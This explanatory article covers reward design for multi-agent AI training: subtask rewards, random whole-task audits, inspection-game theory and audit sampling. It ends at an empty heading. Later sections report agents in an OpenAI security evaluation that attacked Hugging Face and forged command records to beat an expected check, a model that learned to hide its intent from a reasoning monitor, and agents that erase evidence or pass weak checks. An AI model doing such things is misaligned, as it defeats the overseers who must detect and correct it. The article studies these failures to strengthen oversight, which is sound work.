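# Random whole-task grading and mixed outcome-process rewards for AI agents trained on subtasks

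## How agent work can pass every part and fail as a whole

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. For long tasks, developers increasingly use several agents. A model called the orchestrator splits the task into pieces, assigns them to other models called subagents, and combines their results. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code can all work this way. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that Claude Code used an average of 134 subagents per task on the hardest problems of LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects.

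Developers train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring a whole project is slow and expensive, while scoring one part is often quick, so developers have a reason to reward each part separately. A reward based on a check of one part alone is a subtask reward. Finished work can pass every one of these checks and still not do what the user asked. Detecting this requires a whole-task grade, an end-to-end judgement of the finished work. Two remedies use this grade without relying on it entirely. One applies it to a random sample of runs, and the other mixes it with the subtask rewards.

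### A sales report in four parts

Suppose a company wants a report of last quarter's sales by region, and four components produce it. The collector pulls invoices from the shops' systems. The cleaner removes duplicates and writes a table of amounts, the calculator adds up the table by region, and the reporter turns the totals into two pages of text and a chart.

Each component has its own test. The cleaner may write amounts in dollars or thousands of dollars, as long as the column header names the unit, and its test accepts either. The calculator ignores the header and treats every number as dollars, but its test uses a small table in dollars, so the problem doesn't show up. Suppose the northern region sold $4.2 million and the cleaner writes this as 4,200, in thousands. The calculator returns $4,200, and the reporter produces a fluent paragraph, with a matching chart, saying the north had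 a terrible quarter. All four tests pass. It is hard to say which component is at fault, because changing either the cleaner or the calculator would fix the problem.

The four tests are partial checks, meaning they take few resources to run but don't cover the whole requirement. Work that passes these checks but fails the whole-task grade is an undetected failure.

Component tests do catch ordinary failures. If each of the four components passes its own test in 95% of runs, independently of the others, all four pass in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of runs. In the remaining 19%, at least one test fails, and the developers can see which. If the unit mismatch then spoils a fifth of the runs in which everything passed, true success drops to 0.81 × 0.8, or about 65%, and 16% of all runs are undetected failures. Each component's average subtask reward is 0.95 with or without the mismatch. More training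 on those rewards would not help much, because even if every component passed its test every time, a fifth of the reports would still be wrong if the cleaner's habit stayed the same.

The problem would be worse if the cleaner's test accepted only values in thousands. A cleaner that switched to dollars would fix it, but would fail the test and lose reward.

### How often this happens

The best-documented cases come from coding. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to make 199 changes to a software library. They told it to write tests for new features but not to run the test suite. The agent failed 82 of the tasks. In 19 of those failures, every test it had written passed, but the full suite showed that the change had broken something that used to work.

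Compared with the 117 tasks it completed, that is about one undetected failure in seven. Other measurements are well below or well above that rate. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of bug fixes, runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all the developers' tests on accepted fixes from three older tools, and 7.8% failed. The failure rate was much higher in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software stage by stage. The agent's own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from agents misreading the request rather than from parts that don't fit together. The invented figure of one fifth is at least within the range of these measurements.

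In these coding benchmarks, the boundary is mostly between new code and old code, or between a program and its hidden tests. Li and colleagues' study of parallel subagents is more relevant to boundaries between agents. In one job, a subagent wrote code that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected strings such as "755". The first integrated test run produced nine failures, which the main agent then had to reconcile. In another job, the main agent assigned the parsers, the documentation and other surrounding parts to five subagents, but did not assign the core module to anyone. The package passed none of the official tests, and no subtask reward could have detected the omission because no subtask covered the core module.

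Still, unit-style mismatches were rare in that study. The researchers annotated 1,062 runs and found 804 instances of coordination failure. Only five were missing agreements between agents about an interface, while 213 were agents writing over each other's files. The sales example is best seen as the simplest case of a broader problem, in which combining the parts spoils work that looked finished. Because the study observed finished products, it doesn't show that subtask rewards caused the failures. Little is public about how companies train these teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, found that Moonshot's Kimi was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The public material on Codex and Claude Code did not disclose whether their makers train coordination.

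Writing down the unit would probably help, but it might not be enough. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested roughly this fix. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the methods of a Python class, one with instructions to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. The merged code passed 58% of its tests when the agents had full documentation and 25% when they had only method signatures. A single agent that wrote the whole class scored 89% and 56%. Full documentation raised both scores by about 33 points, but the pair still scored about 30 points below the single agent. That gap probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, because the experiment deliberately gave the pair conflicting instructions and hid from them the code that sets up the shared data, which the single agent could see. When a third agent with the full documentation merged the incompatible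 halves, the score returned to 89%.

So a good specification and one reader who has all of it help a lot and take less effort than retraining, but they are not always available. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that in conventional software the interface is a document, fixed at design time, that a tester can test against. Between agents, the interface is whatever the upstream agent produces during the run. The cleaner's choice of unit is an interface of this second kind.

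### From reward to behaviour

The way a reward works explains why subtask rewards don't fix the mismatch. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. Training changes the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, which determine the probabilities.

Suppose the model produced response yᵢ to prompt x. The training procedure moves the parameters a small step along

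Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gave to that response and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that would raise it fastest. The multiplier Aᵢ is the advantage: how much better or worse the response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing. The baseline matters because a raw score means little by itself. A reward of 0.9 is good news if other attempts get 0.5 and bad news if they get 1.

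Group-relative training, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. In the formulation of Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the trainer samples K responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the response's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some versions skip the division and use rᵢ − r̄.

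If one model does all four parts of the sales job in eight sampled runs, the percentages above predict about five sound runs, one with the unit mismatch, and two in which a single component fails its test. If each run's reward is the average of its four subtask rewards, the sound runs and the mismatched run get 1, the other two get 0.75, and the mean across the eight runs is about 0.94. The mismatched run therefore has an advantage of +0.06, the same as a sound run, so training makes the habit of using thousands of dollars slightly more likely. (Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage +0.54 but doesn't change its sign.)

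With whole-task grading, where a correct report gets 1 and anything else gets 0, the same eight runs average 0.625. Relative to that average, sound runs get +0.375 and the mismatched run gets −0.625, so the habit becomes less likely.

This only works because the group contains both kinds of run. If all eight had the mismatch, all eight would score 0 and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the whole-task grade. If the developers instead train the cleaner separately, its group would be eight attempts at cleaning. Attempts in dollars and attempts in thousands would score the same, so the choice of unit would depend on chance or on whatever else happens to correlate with reward.

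An outcome reward is based only on the final result, and a process reward is based on intermediate steps or parts. For the sales report, the whole-task grade gives an outcome reward, and the four subtask rewards are process rewards. These labels depend on which task is being trained, so for somebody training only the cleaner, the cleaner's test gives an outcome reward. An outcome reward of 0 gives no hint about which of the four components went wrong. Process rewards provide that hint, but they can reinforce things the user doesn't want.

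The whole-task grade can be wrong too. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a web framework, in which an agent was asked to make an explicit "flush" command push waiting output through. The agent instead made every write operation flush and left the explicit command ineffective. The patch passed because the official check tested only whether a flush had happened at some point. A test suite works as a whole-task grade only to the extent that it covers what the user wanted.

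### What a whole-task grade costs

The whole-task grade is much better, and applying it to every run is sometimes right. The difficulty is that it takes more resources than it may seem, because grading one of the cleaner's attempts on the whole task requires running the other three components as well.

Suppose each partial check costs one cent and each whole-task grade costs five dollars, which covers finishing the run and having a strong model recompute the totals from the invoices. A training run of 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each, produces 256,000 attempts at the whole job. The partial checks cost about $10,000. Grading every attempt costs $1.28 million, and grading one in twenty costs $64,000. If a whole-task grade cost ten cents, grading every attempt would cost $25,600, and most developers would pay that rather than sample.

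Five dollars is not a high price for long agent work. The 2,124 runs in the parallel-subagent study by Li and colleagues cost $20,780 at list prices, just under ten dollars each, and one pass through the 112 tasks of LoopsBench can cost $11,354, or about a hundred dollars per task. These figures cover the agents' work and not the grading, but the agents must do that work before the whole task can be graded.

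*PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system for speeding up existing code that avoids running the full test suite because, according to the paper, doing so is impractical on large repositories. The system traces which tests a change affects and runs only those, which cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one benchmark. Where such tracing works, it may remove much of the need for audits. It would not help with the sales report, because no test there checks the cleaner and calculator together.

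### Two remedies and their settings

Under random auditing, each run earns its ordinary reward s, and with probability p the developers audit it by applying the whole-task grade or another trusted check. If the audit finds a failure, they subtract a penalty F from the reward. A run with the unit mismatch then earns s − pF on average. With p = 0.05 and F = 2, the average loss is 0.1.

The other remedy puts the whole-task result into the reward directly:

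r = w · O + (1 − w) · S

O is the outcome reward, S is the average of the subtask rewards, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The advantages for the eight runs above, without division by the standard deviation, are as follows.

| Kind of run | Parts only (w = 0) | Equal mix (w = 0.5) | Whole only (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (5 runs) | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| Unit mismatch (1 run) | +0.06 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
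| One part failed (2 runs) | −0.19 | −0.41 | −0.63 |

The equal mix ranks the three kinds of run sensibly, while the whole-task reward alone scores a mismatch the same as a failed component. In this group, any weight on the whole-task reward above about 0.09 makes the mismatched run's advantage negative. If the numbers were swapped, so that five runs had the mismatch and one was sound, the weight would have to exceed a third. The whole-task reward therefore needs more weight when the mismatch is already common.

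Developers can combine the remedies by computing O only for audited runs. Either way, they have these things to settle:

- The audit probability p, which sets most of the bill. It can be the same for every run or higher for some than for others.
- The penalty F. A small one may leave the bad habit profitable, since deterrence depends on how pF compares with what the habit gains. A large one makes any mistake by the grader expensive.
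- The weight w of the whole-task reward, if the developers mix rewards.
- How much variance in the reward they can tolerate. This follows from the other settings more than it is a setting itself. At p = 0.05, nineteen out of twenty mismatched runs escape and the twentieth loses F, so identical behaviour gets very different rewards and each training update is noisier.
- The credit rule, which decides how much of a whole-task success or failure each component receives.

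The credit rule matters a great deal when four separately trained models fill the roles, but hardly at all when one model fills all four. Splitting the blame equally penalizes the collector and the reporter for a mismatch in units between the other two. Blaming only the calculator, because the wrong number first appears in its output, leaves the cleaner's behavior uncorrected. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) found the same pattern in teams of coding agents, where one agent's broken contract silently made another agent's correct work useless. There is little research on finer rules. Of the 84 works that Zhang retained, 23 attach their reward signals to whole agents and only two to individual messages, such as the table that the cleaner passes on.

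## The inspection game: how often to check and how much to penalise

Game theorists studied p and F long before anyone trained a language model. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from the arms-control problems of the 1960s to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The inspected party in these models is usually a person, a company or a state that weighs a gain against the risk of getting caught. Much of the arithmetic also applies to a language model in training, even if the model does no such weighing.

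### When a shortcut stops paying

Call g the extra reward that a run earns by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. An audit happens with probability p and catches the shortcut with probability d, the detection chance. On average, the shortcut then earns g − pdF more than proper work, so it stops paying when

p · d · F > g

If the cleaner's test in the sales example accepts either unit, g is zero and any auditing improves the incentive. If the test accepts only thousands, a single model that fills all four roles and earns the average subtask reward gets 1 for a run in thousands and 0.75 for a run in dollars, so g is 0.25. Auditing one run in twenty with a penalty of 2 is then too little, even if the audit never misses, because the average loss is 0.1, which is less than the gain of 0.25.

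If the audit catches the mismatch 80% of the time, pF has to exceed about 0.31. The developers can keep auditing 5% of runs and raise the penalty above 6.25, or keep the penalty at 2 and audit about 16% of runs. For the training run priced earlier, the first option costs $64,000 and the second $200,000.

Training the cleaner separately makes this worse. Its reward falls from 1 to 0 when it writes dollars, so g is now 1. If the penalty is 2 and the cleaner bears all of it, the developers must audit more than 62.5% of its runs, at a cost of $800,000. If the credit rule instead splits the penalty equally among four components, the cleaner loses at most 0.5 per failure, so even auditing every run would not be enough.

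Repairing the cleaner's test would take less work than any of this, but audits are for faults that nobody has noticed yet. Nobody knows g beforehand for such faults, so the developers have to guess it and leave a margin.

Audits also make mistakes in the other direction. If an audit wrongly fails sound work with probability f, then proper runs lose pfF on average, and the condition becomes

p · (d − f) · F > g

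With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the single model with a penalty of 2 needs audits on 18% of runs instead of 16%, which is a small change. The separately trained cleaner, however, is also penalised for errors made by the other three components, and for the cleaner these penalties are false alarms. If each of those components passes its own test 95% of the time, about 14% of the cleaner's good tables end up in a report that is wrong because of another component. This raises f to about 0.2 and the necessary audit rate to 83%, at which point the developers may as well grade every run. A larger penalty would lower the rate again but would also punish good tables more, and no penalty is large enough once f equals d.

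### Becker's trade-off

The condition depends only on the product of p and F, so halving the audits and doubling the penalty leaves it unchanged. The economist Gary Becker drew this implication for law enforcement in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Inspection costs much more than a threat of punishment, so a society can save money by deterring the same offence with fewer inspectors and heavier fines. For the single model with g = 0.25 and audits that never err, the following settings all deter equally in theory.

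| Audit probability | Penalty | Average loss from the shortcut | Standard deviation of the loss | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $640,000 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | $64,000 |
| 0.5% | 60 | 0.3 | 4.2 | $6,400 |

The equivalence holds only if the offender cares about the average penalty and not its spread. He must also know the audit probability or learn it from experience, which takes a long time when it is 0.5%. The audit must rarely accuse the innocent, because a false alarm now carries a penalty of 60 instead of 0.6. The penalty must also be collectable. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that wealth and participation constraints limit the trade between audit frequency and penalty size for people, who cannot pay a fine larger than everything they own and can decline a job with ruinous penalties.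 An AI agent has neither protection, since its developer writes the reward and can subtract any number. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested whether training then behaves as Becker's formula predicts, using models of one to two billion parameters.

### An inspector who can stop inspecting

So far p has been fixed. Real inspectors have budgets, answer to superiors, and inspect less when they expect to find nothing. The inspection game models this by making the inspector a second player.

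In this example, a worker gains 0.25 from a shortcut and loses 2 if an inspector finds it. An inspection costs the inspector $5. An undetected shortcut costs her $50, while one she finds costs her only the inspection. Each cell shows the inspector's result and then the worker's.

| | Worker does the job properly | Worker takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −$5; 0 | −$5; −1.75 |
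| Inspector doesn't check | $0; 0 | −$50; +0.25 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the worker is always honest, the inspector saves money by not checking. If she never checks, the worker takes the shortcut, which leads her to start checking and him to become honest again. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) solves games with this circular pattern. In the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose at random.

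Each player randomizes only if the other's behaviour makes both options equally good, and this condition determines the probabilities. The worker is indifferent when 2p = 0.25, so the inspector checks with probability p = 12.5%. The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check, 5, equals the expected loss from missed shortcuts, 50q, so the worker takes the shortcut with probability q = 10%.

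If the penalty doubles to 4, the worker is indifferent when 4p = 0.25, so the inspection rate drops to 6.25%. The inspector's payoffs haven't changed, so the violation rate q stays at 10%. With fewer inspections, the share of jobs with an undiscovered shortcut rises slightly, from 8.75% to 9.4%. The heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations, a result the political scientist George Tsebelis published in 1990 under the title *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. Reducing violations in this game requires changing the inspector's payoffs, for example by making a check cheaper. At $2.50 a check, the violation rate halves.

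The paradox that penalties don't matter disappears if the inspector gains from the penalty, as a city does from parking fines. Von Stengel's basic model is zero-sum, so the inspector gains whatever the violator loses. With two periods, one available inspection and one intended violation, the violator acts in the first period with probability 1/(b + 2), where b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. Raising b from 1 to 4 cuts that probability from a third to a sixth.

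### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

The inspector can do much better by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If she commits to checking 13% of jobs, a shortcut loses the worker 0.26 on average and gains 0.25, so the worker does every job properly. She keeps checking even though the worker no longer takes shortcuts. Her average cost falls from $5 per job in the equilibrium above to 65 cents, almost entirely because the shortcuts have stopped.

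The inspection rates, 12.5% and 13%, are nearly the same, but the worker's honesty no longer gives the inspector a reason to stop. Von Stengel shows that this also holds in the repeated game, extending a 1966 result by Michael Maschler. The inspector can use the same randomized schedule as before, and the inspected party behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. That condition matters for a training run with a fixed audit budget, because if the developers use the whole budget in the first half, p is zero in the second half.

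Heavier penalties become useful again when the inspector commits to its audit rates in advance. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that fixes these rates before people file claims. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits a fraction p of high claims, lying earns 2 − 4p on average, which is less than the 1 from an honest low claim once p exceeds a quarter. At exactly a quarter, claimants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they then lie, so the agency has to audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims. They also prove that raising penalties in this setting can never make the agency worse off.

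A training program that audits each run with a fixed 5% probability is committed in this sense, because good behaviour doesn't change the rate. The penalty paradox therefore doesn't arise, but it would if the team cut the rate to save money after two months of clean audits, or if the auditor were a model whose own reward depended on what it found.

### Training the auditor as well

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study the case where the auditor is a model. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to send for a proper check. The solver's answer is sound with probability p_align, and the auditor checks with probability p_audit. The solver gets r_A unless a check finds its answer unsound, in which case it gets the lower r_M. Ω stands for whatever extra reward training gives to a plausible wrong answer. The solver's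 net gain from being sound is

p_audit · (r_A − r_M) − Ω

This is the deterrence condition again, with r_A − r_M as the penalty and Ω as the gain g. The auditor earns r_catch for each unsound answer that it catches, and pays r_fp for each false alarm and r_audit for each check. At the equilibrium,

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

When Ω = 0.25, r_A = 1, r_M = −1, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.5 and r_audit = 0.1, the auditor checks 12.5% of answers and 60% of answers are sound. Lowering r_M to −3 halves the checking rate but leaves the share of sound answers at 60%. Raising r_catch to 2 increases that share to 76%.

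An appendix adds noise to the model, so that with probability ε an answer comes out the opposite of what the solver attempted. The penalty term is then multiplied by 1 − 2ε, in addition to the factor d − f for an imperfect check. With ε = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the checking rate in the example has to rise from 12.5% to about 30%. Long tasks with many parts probably have a large ε, since an agent can do its own part well and the whole task can still fail.

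At equilibrium, many of the answers are unsound, and learning doesn't generally settle there anyway. As the solver improves, the auditor finds less and stops checking, which makes shortcuts worthwhile again. The developers want sound answers with few checks, but no fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium as long as Ω is positive. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models close to that outcome, where they wouldn't stay on their own.

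The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor wrote one assertion, a line of code meant to fail if the program had a bug, or abstained. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round a controller picked one of eight reward tables, and the solver and then the auditor trained on it for 75 steps of GRPO. The controller then scored the pair on other problems, giving 1 for correct code that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. It picked the next table by Thompson sampling, which means it drew a random estimate of each table's value, with more spread for tables it had tried less, and chose the table with the highest estimate.

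Agarwal and colleagues count a hallucination whenever the solver submits wrong code instead of abstaining. Initially, 61.9% of all held-out samples were hallucinations.

| Training | Hallucinations at the end | Solver's reward for abstaining | Solver's reward for wrong code that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 0.1 to 0.55 | −0.55 to 0.35 |
| Fixed default table | 59.8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
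| Fixed binary table | 60.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | 0 | 0 |

The reported 52% reduction compares 28.6% with 59.8%, the best of the three baselines. No baseline moved more than about two points from the start, so picking another would barely change the figure. The last two columns are more of a problem because, in every baseline, abstaining earns exactly as much as wrong code that nobody catches. A solver with any chance of being right therefore does better by submitting. Only a working auditor could change that, and only under the default table, because the binary table doesn't penalise the solver for being caught.

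Training can also reduce hallucinations by making the solver abstain almost all the time. When the researchers trained the solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of samples and hallucinated on 1%. The adaptive solver's abstentions were more useful because they were mostly on problems it would have got wrong. When forced to answer, it failed 86% of the held-out problems on which it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all held-out problems.

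The 32% figure compares the adaptive solver with the solver trained on the fixed binary table, using 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks. The adaptive solver submitted wrong code on 56.75% of the problems and the binary solver on 84%. The original model, without any of this training, did so on 85.25%. The adaptive solver also solved fewer problems than the binary solver. Because it abstained so often, it scored lower under the controller's own scoring rule than the binary solver, the solver trained alone and the original model.

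It isn't clear that adapting to feedback produced the gain. The controller used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, about as often as a uniform random choice would, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. A run that switched tables at random would help show whether the gain came from choosing good tables, from using a variety of them, or from the 11 rounds in which abstaining earned 0.55. Each method had only one training run, so luck could also account for part of the difference.

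The fixed default run is perhaps more instructive for anyone planning to train an auditor. By round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues give the theory's explanation, that checking stopped being worthwhile once correct solutions became common. But the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out samples at the end, so many errors remained to catch. The default table did not penalise the auditor for staying silent about a bug, but penalised it 0.15 for an assertion that missed one and 2 for malformed output, so silence was the safe choice at almost any level of solver quality.

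Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard for such cases but do not test it. A trusted judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share ρ of the rest, and both models are penalised if random review finds a bug. Suppose ρ is 5% and the auditor flags 60% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. The judge then reviews 62% of bad answers and 14.5% of good ones. With the same d and f and a penalty of 2, a bad answer loses about 0.96 more than a good one on average, well above a gain of 0.25. If the auditor stops flagging answers, the difference drops to 0.07. Random review still finds some errors, but the gain from a bad answer outweighs the expected loss unless the penalty exceeds about 7.

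Like decomposed agent work, the experiment has two separately rewarded models whose results depend on each other. Otherwise the two are very different. In the experiment, each problem takes one response, no component passes work to the next, and a full set of tests graded every program, so there was no need to limit how often whole tasks were graded.

### When the evidence can disappear

An agent that can edit files and logs can lower d, which we have so far treated as a property of the audit. Gans and Holden analyse random audits of such agents, assuming that the agents understand the rules.

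Extending the sales example illustrates their result. Suppose the shortcut gains 0.25, with p = 0.05, d = 0.8 and F = 6.25, so the expected penalty equals the gain. If the agent hides its tracks, for instance by deleting the intermediate table, the detection chance d falls to 0.1. This lowers the expected penalty by about 0.22, so the shortcut becomes worthwhile again if hiding reduces the agent's reward by less than that. The drop in expected penalty grows with both p and F, which is why stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. A penalty above 50 would deter the agent even if hiding took nothing off its reward, but no penalty would deter it if hiding cut the detection chance to zero.

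Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent if some evidence survives concealment and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the developers will audit. Where an agent can erase the evidence, the developers need another deterrent. They can make hiding harder or reduce the gain from the violation, for example by giving credit for stopping. In the sales report, a cleaner might get partial reward for reporting a conflict over units instead of guessing.

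Their main case is the break-in of July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but kept attacking because the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had obtained those answers. They looked for ways to defeat the check, and some worked out how to make a record of their commands show actions they hadn't taken. OpenAI's grader ran no such check. Expecting an audit changed the agents' behaviour, but much of the change was an effort to conceal what they had done.

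Concealment can also appear in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Truthgate* (2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while a monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. Too much training against the first monitor taught the model to hide its intent and keep cheating. Those percentages are values of d, and a developer who sets F assuming that d is 0.95 may end up with a much lower d.

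Evidence on people supports this. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes a field experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Randomly chosen villages learned before construction that an audit was certain, and engineers later estimated what each road had actually cost. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points, but roughly a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. The audits also displaced some of the corruption, as project officials hired more of their relatives. Raising p twenty-five-fold therefore left most of the problem in place, which suggests that the audits proved too little wrongdoing or that the penalties were too light. The experiment is good evidence that audits work on people who know about them, but weak evidence of how large any effect on a model would be.

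### What changes when gradient updates replace a decision

Becker's offender thinks about a punishment before he acts, whereas a model in training is changed slightly by the reward it receives after a run. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) similarly treats an AI's preferences as shorthand for coherent behaviour.

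For the direction of training, the thin sense is enough. Suppose a model uses thousands of dollars with probability π and dollars otherwise. Under the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the average push on the log-odds of the habit is proportional to

π(1 − π) · (g − pdF)

The second factor is the deterrence condition. When pdF exceeds g, the habit becomes rarer over many updates, even if the agent never reasons about penalties. The first factor has no counterpart in Becker, because an offender can consider a lawful life he has never tried, while training can only compare behaviours that occur in its runs. This factor makes training's effect on the habit about eleven times weaker when 99% of runs have the habit than when 12.5% do. The effect falls to zero in the case described earlier, where every run has the mismatch.

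Becker's approach of auditing less often and penalising more heavily fares worse, at least under GRPO. In the sales-report example, the group of eight runs has five sound runs, one mismatched run and two with a failed part. If an audit catches the mismatch and the penalty is 2, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the mismatched run an advantage of −2.44. With a penalty of 50, it gets −2.47. The larger penalty also inflates the standard deviation, so it barely changes the push against the mismatch, and auditing less often would weaken deterrence. The larger penalty also does damage by raising the advantage of the runs with a failed part from +0.09 to +0.34, almost level with the sound runs at +0.36. Versions of GRPO that skip the division keep the full effect of the penalty, but they make a very large update whenever an audit finds something.

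A person can respond to a notice that 13% of jobs face inspection, but during training the rate matters because penalties arrive at that rate, whether or not anyone mentions it. Describing incentives in the prompt may do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that it had no detectable effect on success over 240 runs with two models. That experiment was about getting agents to do tasks well, though, and a warning about cheating might work differently. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, finds nothing in its record that matches classical deterrence, which requires the offender to anticipate a sanction. The Hugging Face agents come close to a counterexample because they anticipated a check, although what they stood to lose was credit for their answers.

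The hardest question is whether a model will keep complying after training, when penalties stop. Its parameters don't change when the audits end, so a habit that training removed can stay removed. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that developers can't count on this, because reinforcement learning gives the same reward to a model that always complies as to one that complies only when detection is likely. The model may learn a norm only as a penalty to avoid when someone is looking. Random audits answer part of this objection. If developers wait until the work is finished and then choose at random which runs to audit, nothing in a run can indicate whether they will audit it, so a model can't learn to behave well only in audited runs. Random selection doesn't stop it from learning to tell training from real use, or audited kinds of task from kinds that nobody audits.

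## Audit sampling: what a limited number of whole-task grades can show

If the developers audit one in twenty attempts during the training run priced earlier, they get 12,800 whole-task grades. For the other 243,200 attempts, they have only the results of the partial checks. A few dozen grades are enough to find out whether undetected failures occur, and a few hundred are enough to estimate how common they are, but even thousands can be too few to train the model.

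Closer study of the unaudited attempts can't replace auditing. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for training in which an imperfect automatic check supplies the whole reward. They compare two cases that have the same check and starting model but differ in whether everything the check accepts is correct. Because correctness never enters the reward, the training records have the same probabilities in both cases, even if they include every response and gradient. An alarm based on those records is therefore as likely to go off when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong.

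A rising reward doesn't show that more of the work is correct either. Suppose the share of attempts that the check accepts rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 10% to 25%. The reward goes up, but the share of attempts that are both accepted and correct falls from 72% to 67.5%.

The proof assumes that the check is the only source of information about correctness. Someone who reads the sales report and wonders how a whole region sold only $4,200 has more information, but is already doing an informal audit.

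### Finding out whether failures occur

If a share h of runs would fail the whole-task grade and the developers audit n of them at random, all n pass with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, that probability must be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, developers need 59 audits if the failure rate is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. At five dollars each, these audits cost $295 and $1,495. A training run that audits one in twenty of its 512 attempts per step collects 59 grades within three steps and 299 within twelve. In the previous section, this audit rate with a penalty of 2 was too low to deter the shortcut, but it would expose the shortcut almost immediately, and the developers could then repair the cleaner's test.

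If n audits find no failures, the same formula lets the developers say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is roughly 3/n because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so it is about 5% after 60 audits without a failure and about 1% after 300.

Both calculations assume that audits catch every failure and that runs are independent. If audits catch only 80% of failures, a 5% failure rate looks like 4%, and the number of audits needed rises from 59 to 74. Eight attempts at the same prompt often share a fault, and in the worst case auditing all eight gives no more information than auditing one.

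Undetected failures can only occur among runs that pass the partial checks, so the developers can save money by auditing only those. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) works out the saving for a filter that flags items for review and may miss some. The filter left about 70% of the items unflagged. An audit of 300 unflagged items found no misses, which gave a bound that would have taken about 431 audits if they were sampled from all items. Had the filter left only 20% unflagged, sampling from all items would have taken five times as many audits as sampling from the unflagged ones. In the sales example, 81% of runs pass all four tests, so the saving is only about a fifth. Auditing only passing runs also can't reveal a test that rejects good work, such as a cleaner's test that fails every table in dollars.

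### Estimating how often they occur

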